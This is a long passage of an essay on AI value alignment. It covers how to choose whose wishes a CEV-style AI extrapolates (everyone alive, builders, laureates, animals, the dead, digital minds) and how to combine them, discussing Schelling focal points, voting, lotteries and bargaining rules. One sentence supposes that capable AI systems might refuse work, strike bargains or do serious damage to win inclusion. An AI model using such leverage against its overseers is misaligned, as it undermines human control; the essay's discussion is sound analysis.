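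Two projects that want to cooperate still have to agree on terms. They could both include everyone in every round and get 8 each, or B could include everyone in every round while A did so in only two rounds out of three. A would then average 8.67 and B 6.33. Both do better than the 4 they would get by fighting, so each could use a trigger to enforce this arrangement if they expected to meet often enough. They could also enforce the reverse arrangement and many others, which is roughly the folk theorem of game theory. If A insists on one arrangement and B on another, their triggers go off and both get 4 again. Demski compares the problem to two friends who want to meet at a pub but prefer different pubs, which is the battle of the sexes again.

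A reader of Demski's essay tested it on five examples from Wikipedia's page on the prisoner's dilemma. Climate negotiations, relationships and the Cold War arms race all seemed to fit the pub game well. Advertising didn't, because rival companies face limits on what they can say to each other. The reader also counted doping as a fit because sports bodies can negotiate over rules and testing, although an athlete deciding whether to take drugs still faces something like a prisoner's dilemma. This is one person's judgement of five cases, but it suggests that classifying other cases depends partly on whether the parties can negotiate.

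The choice of an AI's values fits Demski's argument less well, because switching on an AI that shapes the whole future might happen only once. A trigger deters nobody if there is no later round in which to carry out the threat. The reader noted that disarming countries can get round this by giving up a few weapons at a time and checking that the others do the same. AI projects could likewise open their plans to each other in stages. But if a project could change its base unnoticed just before launch, the last stage would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

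### Talking before a deadline

The third premise seems plainly false, since the heads of AI projects can call one another. But Schelling argued that focal points matter even when people can communicate, and he supported this with a game in which two people can talk as much as they like about how to divide $100.

1. Each player keeps a current offer on record. If the two offers are compatible when a bell rings at midnight, the players divide the money accordingly, and otherwise they get nothing.
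2. Changing an offer takes some time, however little, so there is a last moment at which a player can begin to do it.
3. What one player does at that moment comes too late for the other to answer. If the other could still answer, it wouldn't be the last moment.
4. Players who haven't agreed by then must therefore choose without communicating, like the strangers in New York.
5. Both know this from the start. If they also know how the silent round would turn out, neither has to accept anything worse beforehand.

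On these assumptions the players don't need to show up until 11:59. But Schelling warned that the silent round may have no predictable outcome, and that small rule changes can transform it. Suppose, for example, the players keep whatever they have agreed on and lose only the part still in dispute. Then neither has any reason in the silent round to claim less than the full amount, and if both claim all of it they get nothing. The same rule sounds harmless while they are talking.

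The same reasoning applies to two AI projects. Suppose A proposes its own circle, worth 5 to B, and B can refuse and hope to match on "everyone", worth 8, in a silent round. Refusing makes sense only if B thinks the chance of that match is above 62.5 percent. Players with unequal prizes for naming X or Y matched about half the time at best. "Everyone" may well do better than a letter because it is worth the same to both projects, but B would need to be fairly sure that it does.

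The argument also requires a deadline that both sides know and neither can move. A treaty conference might have one, but a race to build AI doesn't. One project could launch while the other still believed they had months left to talk.

Talking can also change which option stands out. In one of Schelling's puzzles, two people win prizes if they choose the same letter, and each knows only their own prizes. One proposes R, and the organiser then forbids any further communication. Of nine people who received this proposal, eight chose R, although it paid them $2 and another letter would have paid $5. Five of the eight people who had proposed R stuck with it. In another puzzle, someone who had lost $16 and the person who found it had to write down compatible claims to the money. A mediator suggested $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, and all 15 respondents followed the suggestion. These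 were small, informal samples, but they suggest that an early public proposal for an AI's values might become focal just because someone made it.

What the choosers have read might also affect which choice seems obvious to them. Schelling asked people with incomes of $100 and $150 to share a $25 tax without communicating, and most divided it in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most chose an equal split. He concluded that much of a negotiator's skill lies in influencing, before the talks begin, how the group defines the problem and which facts it sees. People meeting to choose an AI's values might settle on a different base if they started with population figures than if they started with a list of great scientists.

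Schelling didn't expect people who could talk to always reach the outcome they would have reached in silence. The evidence suggests an even weaker link than he expected, since labels did little more than break ties in the open bargaining that Isoni and colleagues studied. If parties can discuss an AI's values at length, the obviousness of an option will probably matter most when their arguments support several options about equally.

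The fourth premise can hold even among parties with conflicting interests if the clue is strong enough. In one of Schelling's games, three players are each assigned a different letter, A, B or C, and each writes all three letters in some order. If the lists match, the player whose letter comes first gets $3, the second $2 and the third $1. ABC was the choice of 9 of the 12 people assigned A, 10 of the 12 assigned B and 14 of the 16 assigned C. A randomly drawn trio would therefore all have written ABC 55 percent of the time, whereas three people choosing orders at random would match less than 3 percent of the time. But the respondents had all known the alphabet since childhood, and they have no comparable way of ranking populations.

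### The alien vote

All four premises are true, or nearly true, in a story one of Phlebas's readers told about aliens who ask humanity to name its moral spokesman. Everyone votes from a separate bubble, and the winner will decide how humanity uses the aliens' technology. The reader had the aliens kill anyone who didn't vote for the winner, so that people would vote for the person they expected others to choose rather than the one they preferred.

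A single vote among billions will almost never change the winner, so a voter's main concern is to be on the winning side. Suppose you think the Pope has a 60 percent chance of winning and a philosopher you admire has a 5 percent chance. If you assign death a value of zero, you should vote for the philosopher only if you would value living under the philosopher's choices more than 12 times as much as living under the Pope's. Everyone else faces the same calculation, so the Pope could win even if most voters prefer someone else.

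Schelling gave his respondents a milder version of this problem. In the first round of an election, Robinson had received 29 votes, Jones 28, and three other candidates fewer. The respondents had to vote in the second round, and their only stake in the result was a reward for voting with the majority. Twenty of 22 chose Robinson, though they knew nothing about him except his one-vote lead. When Schelling made Jones and Robinson tied in the first round, 16 of 18 chose Jones, probably because he came earlier on the list.

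In the discussion of the alien vote, one person who would have voted for the Pope called him the strongest focal point among individuals but a bad choice for CEV. The story's inventor agreed and concluded that it was probably a mistake to choose a base for being focal, unless focal groups of ten or a hundred people would give dramatically different results. The first person also pointed out that an AI's programmers, unlike the voters in the bubbles, don't have to pick a focal point.

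Some readers disagreed that the Pope would be a bad choice. One expected his values to lead to a world mostly free of disease and poverty, which would be close to utopia compared with most of the alternatives. Another noted that CEV would use what the Pope would want if he were better informed, and that he might then differ from other people in little more than his age. Both based their defense on what the Pope wants or would come to want, not on how many votes he could expect.

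*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* similarly distinguishes the moral verdict that a very diverse population would converge on from the claim that something is good. The two can be related. Schelling thought that an outcome can attract attention because people know each other's standards of fairness and see that it meets them. Its prominence is then some evidence of what the parties think is fair. But Robinson's prominence came from one extra vote, so it was not evidence about his merits.

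An inferior option can still be the right one to choose in a true coordination game. Suppose two projects, A and B, both value base X at 7 and base Y at 9 but get nothing unless they choose the same one. X is more prominent, and A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B will choose it and a 40 percent chance that B will choose Y. The expected value to A is then 4.2 for X and 3.6 for Y, so A should choose X. But if the projects could talk, they would agree on Y, and if A could act alone, it could choose Y without considering what B expected.

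## Choosing the population: everyone alive, the builders, the distinguished, animals, the dead

Yudkowsky's extrapolation base is everyone now alive. On Arbital he defends this choice against larger populations, such as all mammals or everyone who has ever lived, and against a much smaller one, the people who helped build the AI. Some of his reasons are moral and amount to not being "a jerk" to anyone. Others are political and concern who could protest or stop supporting the project. He also thinks people can agree on a simple boundary more easily than on a complicated one.

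### Animals and alien minds

Someone who thinks animals matter might want to include all mammals in the base. Yudkowsky first replies that this could be a mistake, and hard to undo. A CEV of humankind can still add animals later if people would want that on reflection. But if animals are in the base from the start and people would not want them there, the animals' own wishes would count in deciding whether to remove them.

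Yudkowsky's second reply is that extrapolated animals might want terrible things. Other mammals far outnumber people, so humans would be a small minority if every mammal had equal weight. He imagines the animals outvoting humans and choosing a world in which today's animals rule as god-emperors over other, suffering animals. Someone can care a great deal about animals' welfare and still not want animals to make the decision.

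A participant in the discussion under *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* suspected that nobody could extrapolate the wishes of simpler creatures. Another asked for evidence that humans are complex enough for extrapolation and dolphins aren't, and expected that any technique that worked on people would also work on many other species. The first participant answered that the lack of a threshold was the problem. The same reasoning that includes dolphins would also include parrots, then rodents, and eventually parasitic wasps. The larvae of these wasps eat other insects alive, and it isn't clear what a wasp would want if it understood that.

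Yudkowsky's first reply depends on his view that what is right, for a given person, is what that person would want after full extrapolation. If extrapolated humans decided not to care about pigs, then on his view the demand to protect pigs was never justified. Someone who thinks cruelty to pigs is wrong regardless of what humans would conclude has no reason to accept this. The philosophers Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, find it far from obvious that developers should align AIs with human preferences at all, because humanity includes sociopaths and sadists.

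The third reply is about whose influence should be used to protect animals. Suppose each person has 100 points of influence to spend on the questions they care about, and a vegan would spend 60 on animals. That leaves the vegan 40 for everything else, while a neighbour who doesn't care about animals still has 100. If the animals had their own points, the vegan could keep more for other questions. The vegan may think that more just, but the neighbour may not, and Yudkowsky sees no reason for the programmers to side with either. Making the vegan spend the points seems to him a fair way to avoid a fight over who rules the world.

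He also expects the loss to be small. With a superintelligent AI to provide for them, few people would gain much from hurting animals, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. That fits CEV's rule that blocking something takes less agreement than bringing it about. The same rule would make it hard for the vegan to achieve anything more ambitious, such as remaking the wild so that predators no longer kill.

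Yudkowsky gives similar replies about intelligent aliens. He argues that many might have wishes as foreign to ours as a parasitic wasp's, that extrapolated humans can choose to include them later, and that no aliens are here to object. "All intelligent beings" is a short phrase, so simplicity doesn't rule it out, but an AI would have to guess who the aliens are and what they want, and nobody could check its guesses.

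### The builders alone

Yudkowsky sees that his first two replies about animals would also let a project's members leave out the rest of humankind. On that reasoning, if everyone ought to have a say, the members' own extrapolated wishes will give them one. The members can also care about other people's welfare without extrapolating those people's wishes, which might contain "some spectacular horror".

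The case for including all people and no other mammals in the base therefore depends on the third reply. People can sponsor a project, let it go ahead, or get angry at what looks like an attempt to take over the world. Other mammals can't, so Yudkowsky places them outside the Schelling point of giving everyone an extrapolated vote.

One participant in a later online debate based their whole argument on this. They said that places in the base go to those whose cooperation you need to get the AI built, regardless of moral status, and that people who love animals will bring that love in with them. Another participant doubted that Yudkowsky meant this, and thought he named humankind because its values are the ones he cares about. The same person pointed out that if the base is a bargain, heads of state and employees of AI companies will probably get much more than an equal share.

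On Arbital, Yudkowsky also argues that individuals inside a project will find it hard to win support for a base that favours themselves. He compares them to two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither wants an AI with the other's figure built in, but both could accept an AI that works out the mass from evidence, especially before they know what it will find. Alice and Bob can likewise agree on a method while expecting different answers from it. If Alice asks Carol to support a CEV of Alice alone, she has to persuade Carol that Alice's extrapolated wishes are closer to Carol's than Bob's are. Yudkowsky thinks they might as well extrapolate everyone instead. But Alice and Carol could also conclude that they resemble each other and leave Bob out, so the argument is strongest when nobody knows who resembles whom.

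Yudkowsky describes one case in which all his reasons for including everyone fail. Suppose that 90 percent of people would, even after full reflection, approve of a world where they could own artificial people and hurt them, and that the project's members belong to the other 10 percent. Fairness to the majority conflicts with fairness to the artificial people. The majority neither supports nor permits the project, so it has no support to withdraw. The members also can't defer to the majority's better judgement, because by their own standards its judgement is worse. Yudkowsky's remedy is to keep everyone in the base but give the contributors a veto.

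"The builders" is also a vague group. For the veto, Yudkowsky would weight contributors by how much they contributed, and he suggests several measures without choosing among them. The weight could depend on what people did, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, or how much they did out of what they could have done. A billionaire who gave a million dollars and an engineer who worked for ten years would probably prefer different measures.

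### Children, uncontacted tribes and the dead

Yudkowsky wants the base to include babies and tribes that have never heard of AI, though neither can withdraw support from an AI project. Both would be left out if the power to object were the only way to qualify. He would also include any cryonics patients (people frozen after death in the hope of revival) whom future technology could bring back. The table lists his four reasons and the groups each one covers.

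| Yudkowsky's reason | Where it is weakest | Who else could claim it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring powerless dead ones | Cryonics patients, who are legally dead | Animals, for anyone who thinks their wishes count |
| They will be present in the future that the AI shapes | People who will die before the AI does much | Animals, and people not yet born |
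| Their relatives might take offence | Tribes whose relatives haven't heard of AI either | The dead, who also have relatives |
| It keeps the boundary simple | Children, because "all adults" is simple too | Any group with a short description |

None of the first three reasons singles out living humans, so the case for choosing them depends heavily on the fourth. That reason works fairly well for uncontacted tribes, because "everyone who has heard of AI" would be very hard to apply and "everyone alive" avoids the problem. It works less well for children, because most countries already limit voting to adults, and people used to that rule might find it just as natural here.

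Yudkowsky's first reply about animals would also justify leaving out children, because parents' extrapolated wishes would presumably protect them. To include a two-year-old but not a pig, you have to claim that the child's wishes count in their own right and the pig's don't. Most people would agree, but that is a moral judgement, and it doesn't follow from who has the power to protest or from how simple the boundary is.

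In 2004, Yudkowsky had already considered someone like a member of an uncontacted tribe. In one version of his story, Fred, the man who wanted the diamond, is a hunter-gatherer from islands where nobody has heard of AI. Fred may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he wouldn't want anyone to build an AI that filled the solar system with paperclips. He would need years of education before he could specify what an AI should do instead, and he might reach different answers depending on how those years went. His present wishes are therefore more useful for ruling out futures than for choosing one.

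The dead are harder for Yudkowsky to exclude than animals or aliens, because their wishes would be the least foreign to ours and some of them contributed. I. J. Good, for example, a British mathematician who died in 2009, wrote in the 1960s about machines that improve themselves. Yudkowsky's reasons for excluding the dead are politics and simplicity. "The people who are still alive" is an easy group to define, and it includes everyone involved in present-day politics. He adds that most extrapolated people could still choose to include the physicist Leo Szilard, who died in 1964, and that Szilard can't object if they don't.

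Two practical points support him. Demographers estimate that somewhat more than 100 billion people have been born, so the living would have less than a tenth of the weight if everyone who has ever lived were counted. The AI would also know almost nothing about most of the dead. It might reconstruct some of Szilard's wishes from his letters, but few medieval farmers left letters.

It is still slightly unclear who counts as alive. Someone has to decide which cryonics patients doctors will one day be able to revive, and choose a date for the count, since people are born and die every minute. These problems are small compared with deciding which animals are sentient.

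Yudkowsky's reasons are stronger together than separately. The political reason sets a minimum, because leaving out people who could wreck the project encourages them to do so. Simplicity then favours a boundary that people can state without haggling, which brings in many who couldn't wreck the project. But "all adults" would satisfy both reasons almost as well as "everyone alive", and only the moral reason favours the larger group.

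### Five ways to assign weight

The Arbital commenter who saw no strong Schelling point here argued this by imagining five people, each with a proposal. Several have an obvious motive for theirs.

| Who proposes it | Who gets weight | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Each living person, equally | About eight billion equal shares |
| Bob | Every creature an AI could plausibly extrapolate, equally | Humans might be a small minority |
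| Carol, who is rich | People in proportion to their current influence | Governments, investors and the rich would have most of it |
| Dennis, who is old-fashioned | Every human who has ever lived, equally | The living would have less than a tenth |
| Evelyn, who has many children | The people who would have existed in future generations | The shares depend on a forecast of who would have been born |

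The commenter calls these a tiny fraction of the plausible options.

Evelyn's proposal is the most awkward for Yudkowsky. Future people will live with the results for longer than anyone now alive, so his point about being present in the future applies fully to them. He also tests CEV by asking what the ancient Greeks could have built without ruining the future for everyone after them. We are the future generation in that test, and a base of living Greeks would have left us out. Yudkowsky hopes that Greeks who knew more and had thought for longer would have looked after us. Evelyn might not want to rely on that, but her own rule is hard to apply. Who is born in the future depends on what the AI does, so she needs a forecast of who would have been born without it, and people could argue about it indefinitely.

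The commenter objects mainly to Alice. Yudkowsky wants people to cooperate on AI rather than fight over it, and the commenter argues that the natural way to achieve this is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to break the agreement. Equal weight would give nearly every researcher, investor and regulator a reason to break it, because they would lose most of the influence they have now.

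Whether this objection succeeds depends on how bad a fight would be. Suppose ten people can either share control of the future or fight over it. If they fight, Greta and Hugh each have a 30 percent chance of winning all of it, and the other eight each have a 5 percent chance. Suppose also that the value of control is proportional to the share a person holds. An equal split gives Greta 10 percent, and a fight gives her 30 percent on average, so she would rather fight.

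Now suppose a fight has a chance r of leaving nothing worth having. Fighting is then worth 30(1 − r) percent each to Greta and Hugh, so each will accept any share at least that large.

| Chance that a fight ruins everything | Smallest share Greta and Hugh would each accept | What is left for each of the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 5% |
| 1/2 | 15% | 8.75% |
| 2/3 | 10% | 10% |

Equal shares are enough to keep the peace if a fight has more than a two-thirds chance of being ruinous. If the chance is lower, Greta and Hugh will hold out for more.

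Equal shares also work if people's wants are easy to satisfy. If a tenth of a very rich future gave Greta 95 percent of everything she could want, she wouldn't gamble it on a 30 percent chance of the rest. The commenter accepts this for people who just want happy, normal lives. But many people also have wishes about how the whole world should go, and those wishes compete for the same resources however rich the future is.

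Carol's rule has problems too. Somebody would have to measure influence, while Alice's rule needs only a census, and the most influential people would be best placed to dispute the measurement. Anyone who expected Carol's rule would try to gain influence before it took effect, which could start the race it was supposed to prevent.

The commenter doubts that fairness settles the matter either. Suppose you became dictator of the world tomorrow and didn't want to be a jerk. You could divide everything equally among living people or leave things as they are, but people would justifiably object to both.

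In the later online debate, one participant expected a few powerful people to negotiate some ad hoc division, and knew of no bargain that had ever given everyone in the world equal weight. Another replied that one person, one vote is already surprisingly close to how people govern themselves. This participant also expected outsiders to check an AI's values by inspecting its instructions, which favours principles simple enough to check. A third said that if each group refused to join without its own addition, such as animals for vegans, God for Mormons, and great-great-grandparents for ancestor worshippers, there would be no agreement and the powerful would get their way.

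The third participant's point is the best argument for "everyone alive, equally" as a focal point, because it explains why someone who prefers another base might still support this one. It is much less convincing as a prediction about Carol. Small differences in prize money were enough to keep students from matching, and Carol would be giving up far more than that.

### Nobel laureates

*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* argues for choosing Nobel laureates for reasons other than their prominence. Phlebas's first reasons are practical. Even if one brain could be scanned in detail, scanning all seven billion people alive in 2011 might be unaffordable, and many would refuse. If the AI then produced nothing usable and shut itself down, a project that had scanned everyone might have severely disrupted world politics for nothing, and would struggle to get permission to try again. The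 same failure with the laureates would waste a great deal of money and some of the laureates' time.

Phlebas also thought a small group of similar people would be easier to extrapolate. They would contradict one another less, so the AI would find more agreement to act on. Phlebas expected better results from scientists because he or she believed that a life devoted to science takes good character, and that scientists share some refined values, such as delight in the world as it really is, that might get lost among the wishes of billions. If the AI extrapolated everyone instead, and the rest of the design worked, the worst outcome Phlebas foresaw was a future of pure pleasure with nothing else in it.

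Phlebas concedes much of this last point in the same passage, granting that a tribesman with little education might end up with exactly the same values as the laureates after learning more and thinking faster. Phlebas wants the laureates as insurance in case the programmers do the extrapolation badly.

Critics replied that laureates differ from other people mainly by being cleverer, and that CEV is already based on what people would want if they were cleverer. The science prizes reward discoveries, and nobody in the discussion offered evidence that people who make discoveries are kinder than average. One critic wrote that there would surely be better Schelling points for selecting people of good moral character.

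A lottery would solve most of the practical problem, since scanning 1,000 people drawn at random costs no more than scanning 1,000 distinguished ones. Another commenter suggested that if working from a small group were the best way to estimate what humankind wants, a competent AI could discover that. The programmers would then still name everyone as the base, and the AI would use the smaller group only to estimate what everyone wants.

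The similarity Phlebas valued is also a danger. One critic worried about a group with similar backgrounds, brains and ideologies and "unusually large egos". Phlebas relied on the group's size to dilute the influence of any one bad member, but size helps much less when members have similar faults. Suppose the members' departures from the average human view all have the same variance (a measure of spread), and any two members' departures have a correlation of c. The variance of the average departure in a group of n people is then c + (1 − c)/n times the variance for one member.

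- 200 people with unrelated departures: 1/200 = 0.005
- 200 people with a correlation of 0.2: 0.2 + 0.8/200 = 0.204
- 5 people with unrelated departures: 1/5 = 0.2

Even with this modest correlation of 0.2, 200 laureates would represent humankind slightly less reliably than five people chosen at random. The figure is invented, but people of similar age, education and profession surely differ from the average in some of the same ways. That would be welcome only if the shared differences were improvements, as Phlebas believed.

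One critic feared that the AI would harm people outside the chosen group. Phlebas answered that including them in the base might not protect them either. An AI that gives way to every small group may end up doing nothing, but if it doesn't give way, being in the base does little to protect a small group. Either way, people's safety depends mostly on whether the extrapolated group is kind to outsiders. This answer is fair for very small groups, such as a tribe of 200. It is less convincing for larger minorities, since Yudkowsky designed CEV so that a tenth of humanity could block something it strongly opposed.

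The essay *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* suggests that the choice of people may not make a large difference, though Phlebas and the critics all assume it does. It argues that powerful people, including the worst of them, spend most of their days on ordinary concerns, love their friends, and share most people's sense of beauty. Its best guess is that most evil comes from what rulers have to do to keep power, and only a little from people who want evil for its own sake. A ruler whose wishes shaped the whole future would have no rival left to fear.

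If that is right, the laureates would be only a slightly better or worse base than everyone alive, and people could safely choose whichever base was easiest to agree on. If it is wrong, a poor choice could be disastrous and prominence is a bad guide. A participant in the 2011 discussion thought it too convenient to assume that thinking harder would make hostile people's wishes compatible with everyone else's.

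This participant wanted to leave out psychopaths, "suicidal fanatics" and jerks, and argued that those left out might still do well, because the people in the base could choose to take their harmless wishes into account. Yudkowsky says the same of animals. Another participant objected that one person's jerk is another's best friend. Agreeing on a list of jerks would be difficult, and the people on it would have good reason to oppose the project.

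### Digital minds

AI systems and uploads may one day have claims of their own. Dale and Saad note that some AIs could be moral patients, beings whose interests count morally, and that aligning them with human wishes might then violate their rights. Some philosophers would extend the extrapolation base to all sentient beings, including animals and any future digital minds, because they think an AI would then be much less likely to cause suffering on an enormous scale.

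Yudkowsky's distinction between caring about a creature's welfare and extrapolating its wishes may not work for every digital mind. Mogensen argues in *Once More Without Feeling* that an agent could have autonomy that deserves respect even if nothing is good or bad for it. Such an agent would have no welfare to look after, so humans could do right by it only by respecting its choices, and leaving it out of the extrapolation base would be harder to justify.

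Equal weight for each mind causes trouble when minds are easy to copy. If eight billion people shared a base with 72 billion copies of one program, the program would have 90 percent of the weight. Developers also strongly influence what their programs want, so a company could fill the base with voters who agreed with it. Counting all the copies as one voter would prevent this, but it would be harsh on copies that had lived apart for years and become different people.

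One participant in the later debate wanted to include any beings as humanlike as the alien members of *Star Trek*'s Federation, perhaps by letting humanity vote them in. This person argued that if only a quarter of a society's thinking, feeling population were human, it would plainly be wrong for the rest to depend on human goodwill. Another participant thought the question could wait until a CEV of humankind had made everyone wiser. The first replied that that might be too late, because nothing guarantees that extrapolated humans would share their power.

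Digital minds have one advantage over animals. A capable AI system might be able to refuse work, strike bargains or do serious damage, so the political reason for including all living people could come to apply to it as well. That reason would not apply to a digital mind without such power, which would be in the same position as an animal, whatever it could feel.

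## Choosing the procedure: votes, lotteries and bargaining rules

People who agree on whose wishes should count may still disagree about how to combine them. A procedure might be easier to agree on than a result. Yudkowsky gives this as one of CEV's main purposes on Arbital. In his example of two physicists, Millikan thinks an electron has a mass of 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and Nannikan thinks it has a millionth of that. A compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ grams would satisfy neither, since both would think it wrong by a factor of a thousand. They could both accept a method that starts from probability theory and a preference for simple explanations.

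The method can be focal because the physicists already share it. Each has used experiments to answer other questions and knows the other has too, but neither has reason to expect the other to pick any particular compromise figure.

Yudkowsky admits that Millikan and Nannikan will agree more easily if the AI hasn't produced an answer yet, or never tells them what it is. Seeing the AI arrive at Millikan's figure gives Nannikan a motive to find fault with the method. A physicist can at least repeat the measurement, but someone who dislikes CEV's output has nothing similar to check it against, because people who adopt CEV let the procedure define the right output. Yudkowsky therefore wants Alice, Bob and Carol to agree now on what Dennis and Evelyn should do with a later AI, and to set up commitments or checks that hold them to it.

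Not looking at the answer is dangerous too. Yudkowsky imagines ancient Greeks who build CEV and inspect its output before the AI acts. They see a future with no glorious deaths in battle, and may be horrified enough to override the result. But if they don't look, a mistake in their design could turn their world into paperclips. He suggests letting one volunteer look and answer only yes or no, perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no.

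People can also guess what a procedure will produce without running it, as the rich can with equal votes.

### Votes, lotteries and fallback points

Suppose 100 people have to choose one of three futures. Fifty-one want X and 49 want Y, but everyone could live with Z.

| Future | Worth to each of the 51 | Worth to each of the 49 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 100 |
| Z | 70 | 70 |

If they decide by majority vote, they get X. They could instead hold a lottery over persons, also called random dictatorship, in which they draw one name and that person decides. X then has a 51 percent chance, Y has a 49 percent chance, and Z has none, because no one drawn would choose it. The lottery is worth 51 to each member of the majority and 49 to everyone else.

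They could also bargain. The result depends on the fallback point, which is what each person gets if they fail to agree. If the fallback is the lottery, Z is better for everyone. If the fallback is a majority vote, the 51 can count on getting X, so they have no reason to accept Z.

All of these procedures treat the 100 people alike, so the group can't use symmetry to choose among them. Equal voting is probably the most familiar, but Thomas Cederborg, who writes about what goals an AI should have, thinks it would be much more dangerous in a powerful AI than in a country. Cederborg's January 2025 essay *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a 51 percent majority that agrees about everything and would mildly like the other 49 percent to suffer as much as possible. Many voting rules satisfy the Condorcet criterion, meaning they choose any option that beats every other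 in a one-on-one vote. An AI following such a rule would make the 49 percent suffer, however little the majority cared. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cares won't persecute half the population because doing so risks civil war, but a sufficiently powerful AI could do it without that risk.

One remedy is to count how strongly people feel. The AI could rescale each person's ratings of the outcomes so that everyone's ratings have the same variance, then pick the outcome with the highest total. Cederborg objects that this would let anyone who wants exactly one thing decide the future. Suppose there are a million outcomes, and an ordinary person rates half of them +1 and half of them −1, which gives a variance of 1. Bob cares about one outcome and is indifferent among the rest. For his ratings to have the same variance, his favourite has to score about 1,000 points more than everything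 else. An ordinary person can lose at most 2 points if Bob's favourite is chosen, so Bob can outvote almost 500 people who rate it −1.

With N options, Bob's advantage is about √N, so he could outvote eight billion people if there were more than about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options. An AI choosing how to arrange the world, or what successor to build, would have far more options than that.

### Bargaining with people who want others to suffer

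Yudkowsky's account of CEV draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which delegates negotiate as if a random draw would settle the vote, although it won't. This makes a majority compromise with a minority, as the 51 did by accepting Z. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) describes a serious flaw in this procedure. In its example, a few fanatics think everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment an AI could devise, and they sincerely want this rather than claiming to want it as a bargaining tactic. The heretics' delegates must negotiate as if the draw could select that punishment, so they will give up a great deal to get the fanatics to vote for something milder.

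Suppose the fanatics are 1 percent of the population and everybody else wants the same good future. Let that future be worth 1 to each ordinary person, an empty future worth 0, and the fanatics' favourite worth −H. If the delegates don't agree, the draw is worth 0.99 − 0.01H to an ordinary person.

| How bad the fanatics' favourite is | Value of the draw to an ordinary person | The worst deal their delegate would accept |
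|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.89 | One that loses about a tenth of the good future |
| −100 | −0.01 | One that leaves them with nothing |
| −1,000 | −9.01 | One nine times as bad as the good future is good |

The fanatics' power therefore grows with the harm they want to do. This assumes, as Cederborg does, that they prefer a lesser punishment for certain to a 1 percent chance of the worst one. They might settle for less than the table allows, depending on how the delegates divide the gains from avoiding the draw.

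The problem doesn't require extreme numbers. A reader of Cederborg's essay suggested a version with five people, a cake and a sadist who likes spanking people. If a share of the cake is worth 1 to each of the other four and a spanking is worth −5, a random draw gives each of them 4/5 × 1 − 1/5 × 5 = −0.2 on average, so all four would rather let the sadist have the whole cake.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note on Arbital, calling it "more-than-sufficient reason not to start from random-dictator as a negotiation baseline". He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. Bostrom had designed the parliament for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Such a person is unlikely to believe a theory that calls for hurting another theory, but among eight billion people some will certainly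 want to hurt others.

The procedure is hard to repair without creating a new problem. If the delegates stop negotiating as if there will be a lottery, a 51 percent majority can again do what it likes. The delegates could consider only Pareto improvements, which make nobody worse off. But Cederborg argues that anything an AI might do, including nothing, would make at least one of billions of people worse off, so the delegates would have no options left.

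Cederborg suggests giving each person a say over other people's preferences about them. The AI would ignore a preference about Steve unless that preference expressed concern for his well-being or he approved of counting it. Any common-sense reading of this rule removes the fanatics' threat, but somebody still has to choose the reading, because a fanatic might sincerely believe that punishing Steve will save Steve's soul.

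The economist Andrés Salamanca's bargaining theory uses a more limited lottery. Everyone has an equal chance of becoming dictator, but even a fanatic who won could choose only terms that the others preferred to staying out. However, nobody could stay out of a future shaped by a superintelligent AI, so people would first have to agree on what staying out would have been worth. Zhang tested random dictatorship in a laboratory, where players tried to pay jointly for something they would get only if their contributions reached a threshold. The lottery brought contributions closer to what the players thought the thing was worth, but they didn't reach agreement more often, mainly because players who weren't the dictator were reluctant to contribute.

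Bargaining from a fallback point can reward threats even when there is no lottery. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* attributes this to treating an enemy's choice as if it were an accident of nature. It may be worth giving up a lot to stop someone who can't help hurting you, but that is no reason to concede as much to someone who could choose not to. The essay considers several promising alternatives but finds none fully satisfactory.

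### Four ways to divide a gain

Even without threats or fanatics, people can disagree about what a fair bargain is. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes four well-known rules for choosing among agreements that benefit both sides.

- The Nash rule makes the product of the two gains as large as possible.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.
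- The egalitarian rule gives both sides equal gains.
- The utilitarian rule makes the total gain as large as possible.

Suppose A and B are dividing a resource and get nothing if they can't agree. The whole resource is worth 100 to A and 50 to B, so if A gets a fraction s of it, A gains 100s and B gains 50(1 − s).

- The product of the gains is 5,000 × s(1 − s), which is largest when s is 1/2.
- A gets the fraction s of its maximum and B gets 1 − s, and these are equal when s is 1/2.
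- The gains are equal when 100s = 50(1 − s), so s is 1/3.
- The total is 50 + 50s, which is largest when s is 1.

The table compares these results with a case in which the resource is worth up to 100 to either side.

| Rule | A up to 100, B up to 50 | Both up to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50, 25 | 50, 50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 50, 25 | 50, 50 |
| Egalitarian | 33.3, 33.3 | 50, 50 |
| Utilitarian | 100, 0 | Any division |

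If A and B had bargained only when they had equal amounts to gain, they could have split things evenly for years and believed they had the same idea of fairness. They would discover that they disagreed the first time they had unequal amounts to gain.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules can also give different results. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, each worth 1 to whoever gets it, but B can't use more than 50. The Nash rule gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives A 66.7 and B 33.3, because the most A could gain (100) is twice the most B could gain (50). B can point out that both rules would have given 50 each without the cap. The cap only rules out divisions that give B more than half, which neither rule would have produced, so B sees no reason for it to reduce B's share.

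A can answer with a case in which the Nash rule looks worse. Suppose A and B can each get 75, or one can get 100 and the other nothing, or they can choose a mixture of these outcomes. Both rules choose 75 each. Then a new option becomes available that gives A 100 and B 70, which also improves the best available mixtures. The Nash rule now chooses 100 and 70, so B loses 5 because of an option that could have benefited both. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would give each of them 76.9. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses a disagreement between these two rules as an example of how cooperation can fail even when both sides know all the payoffs.

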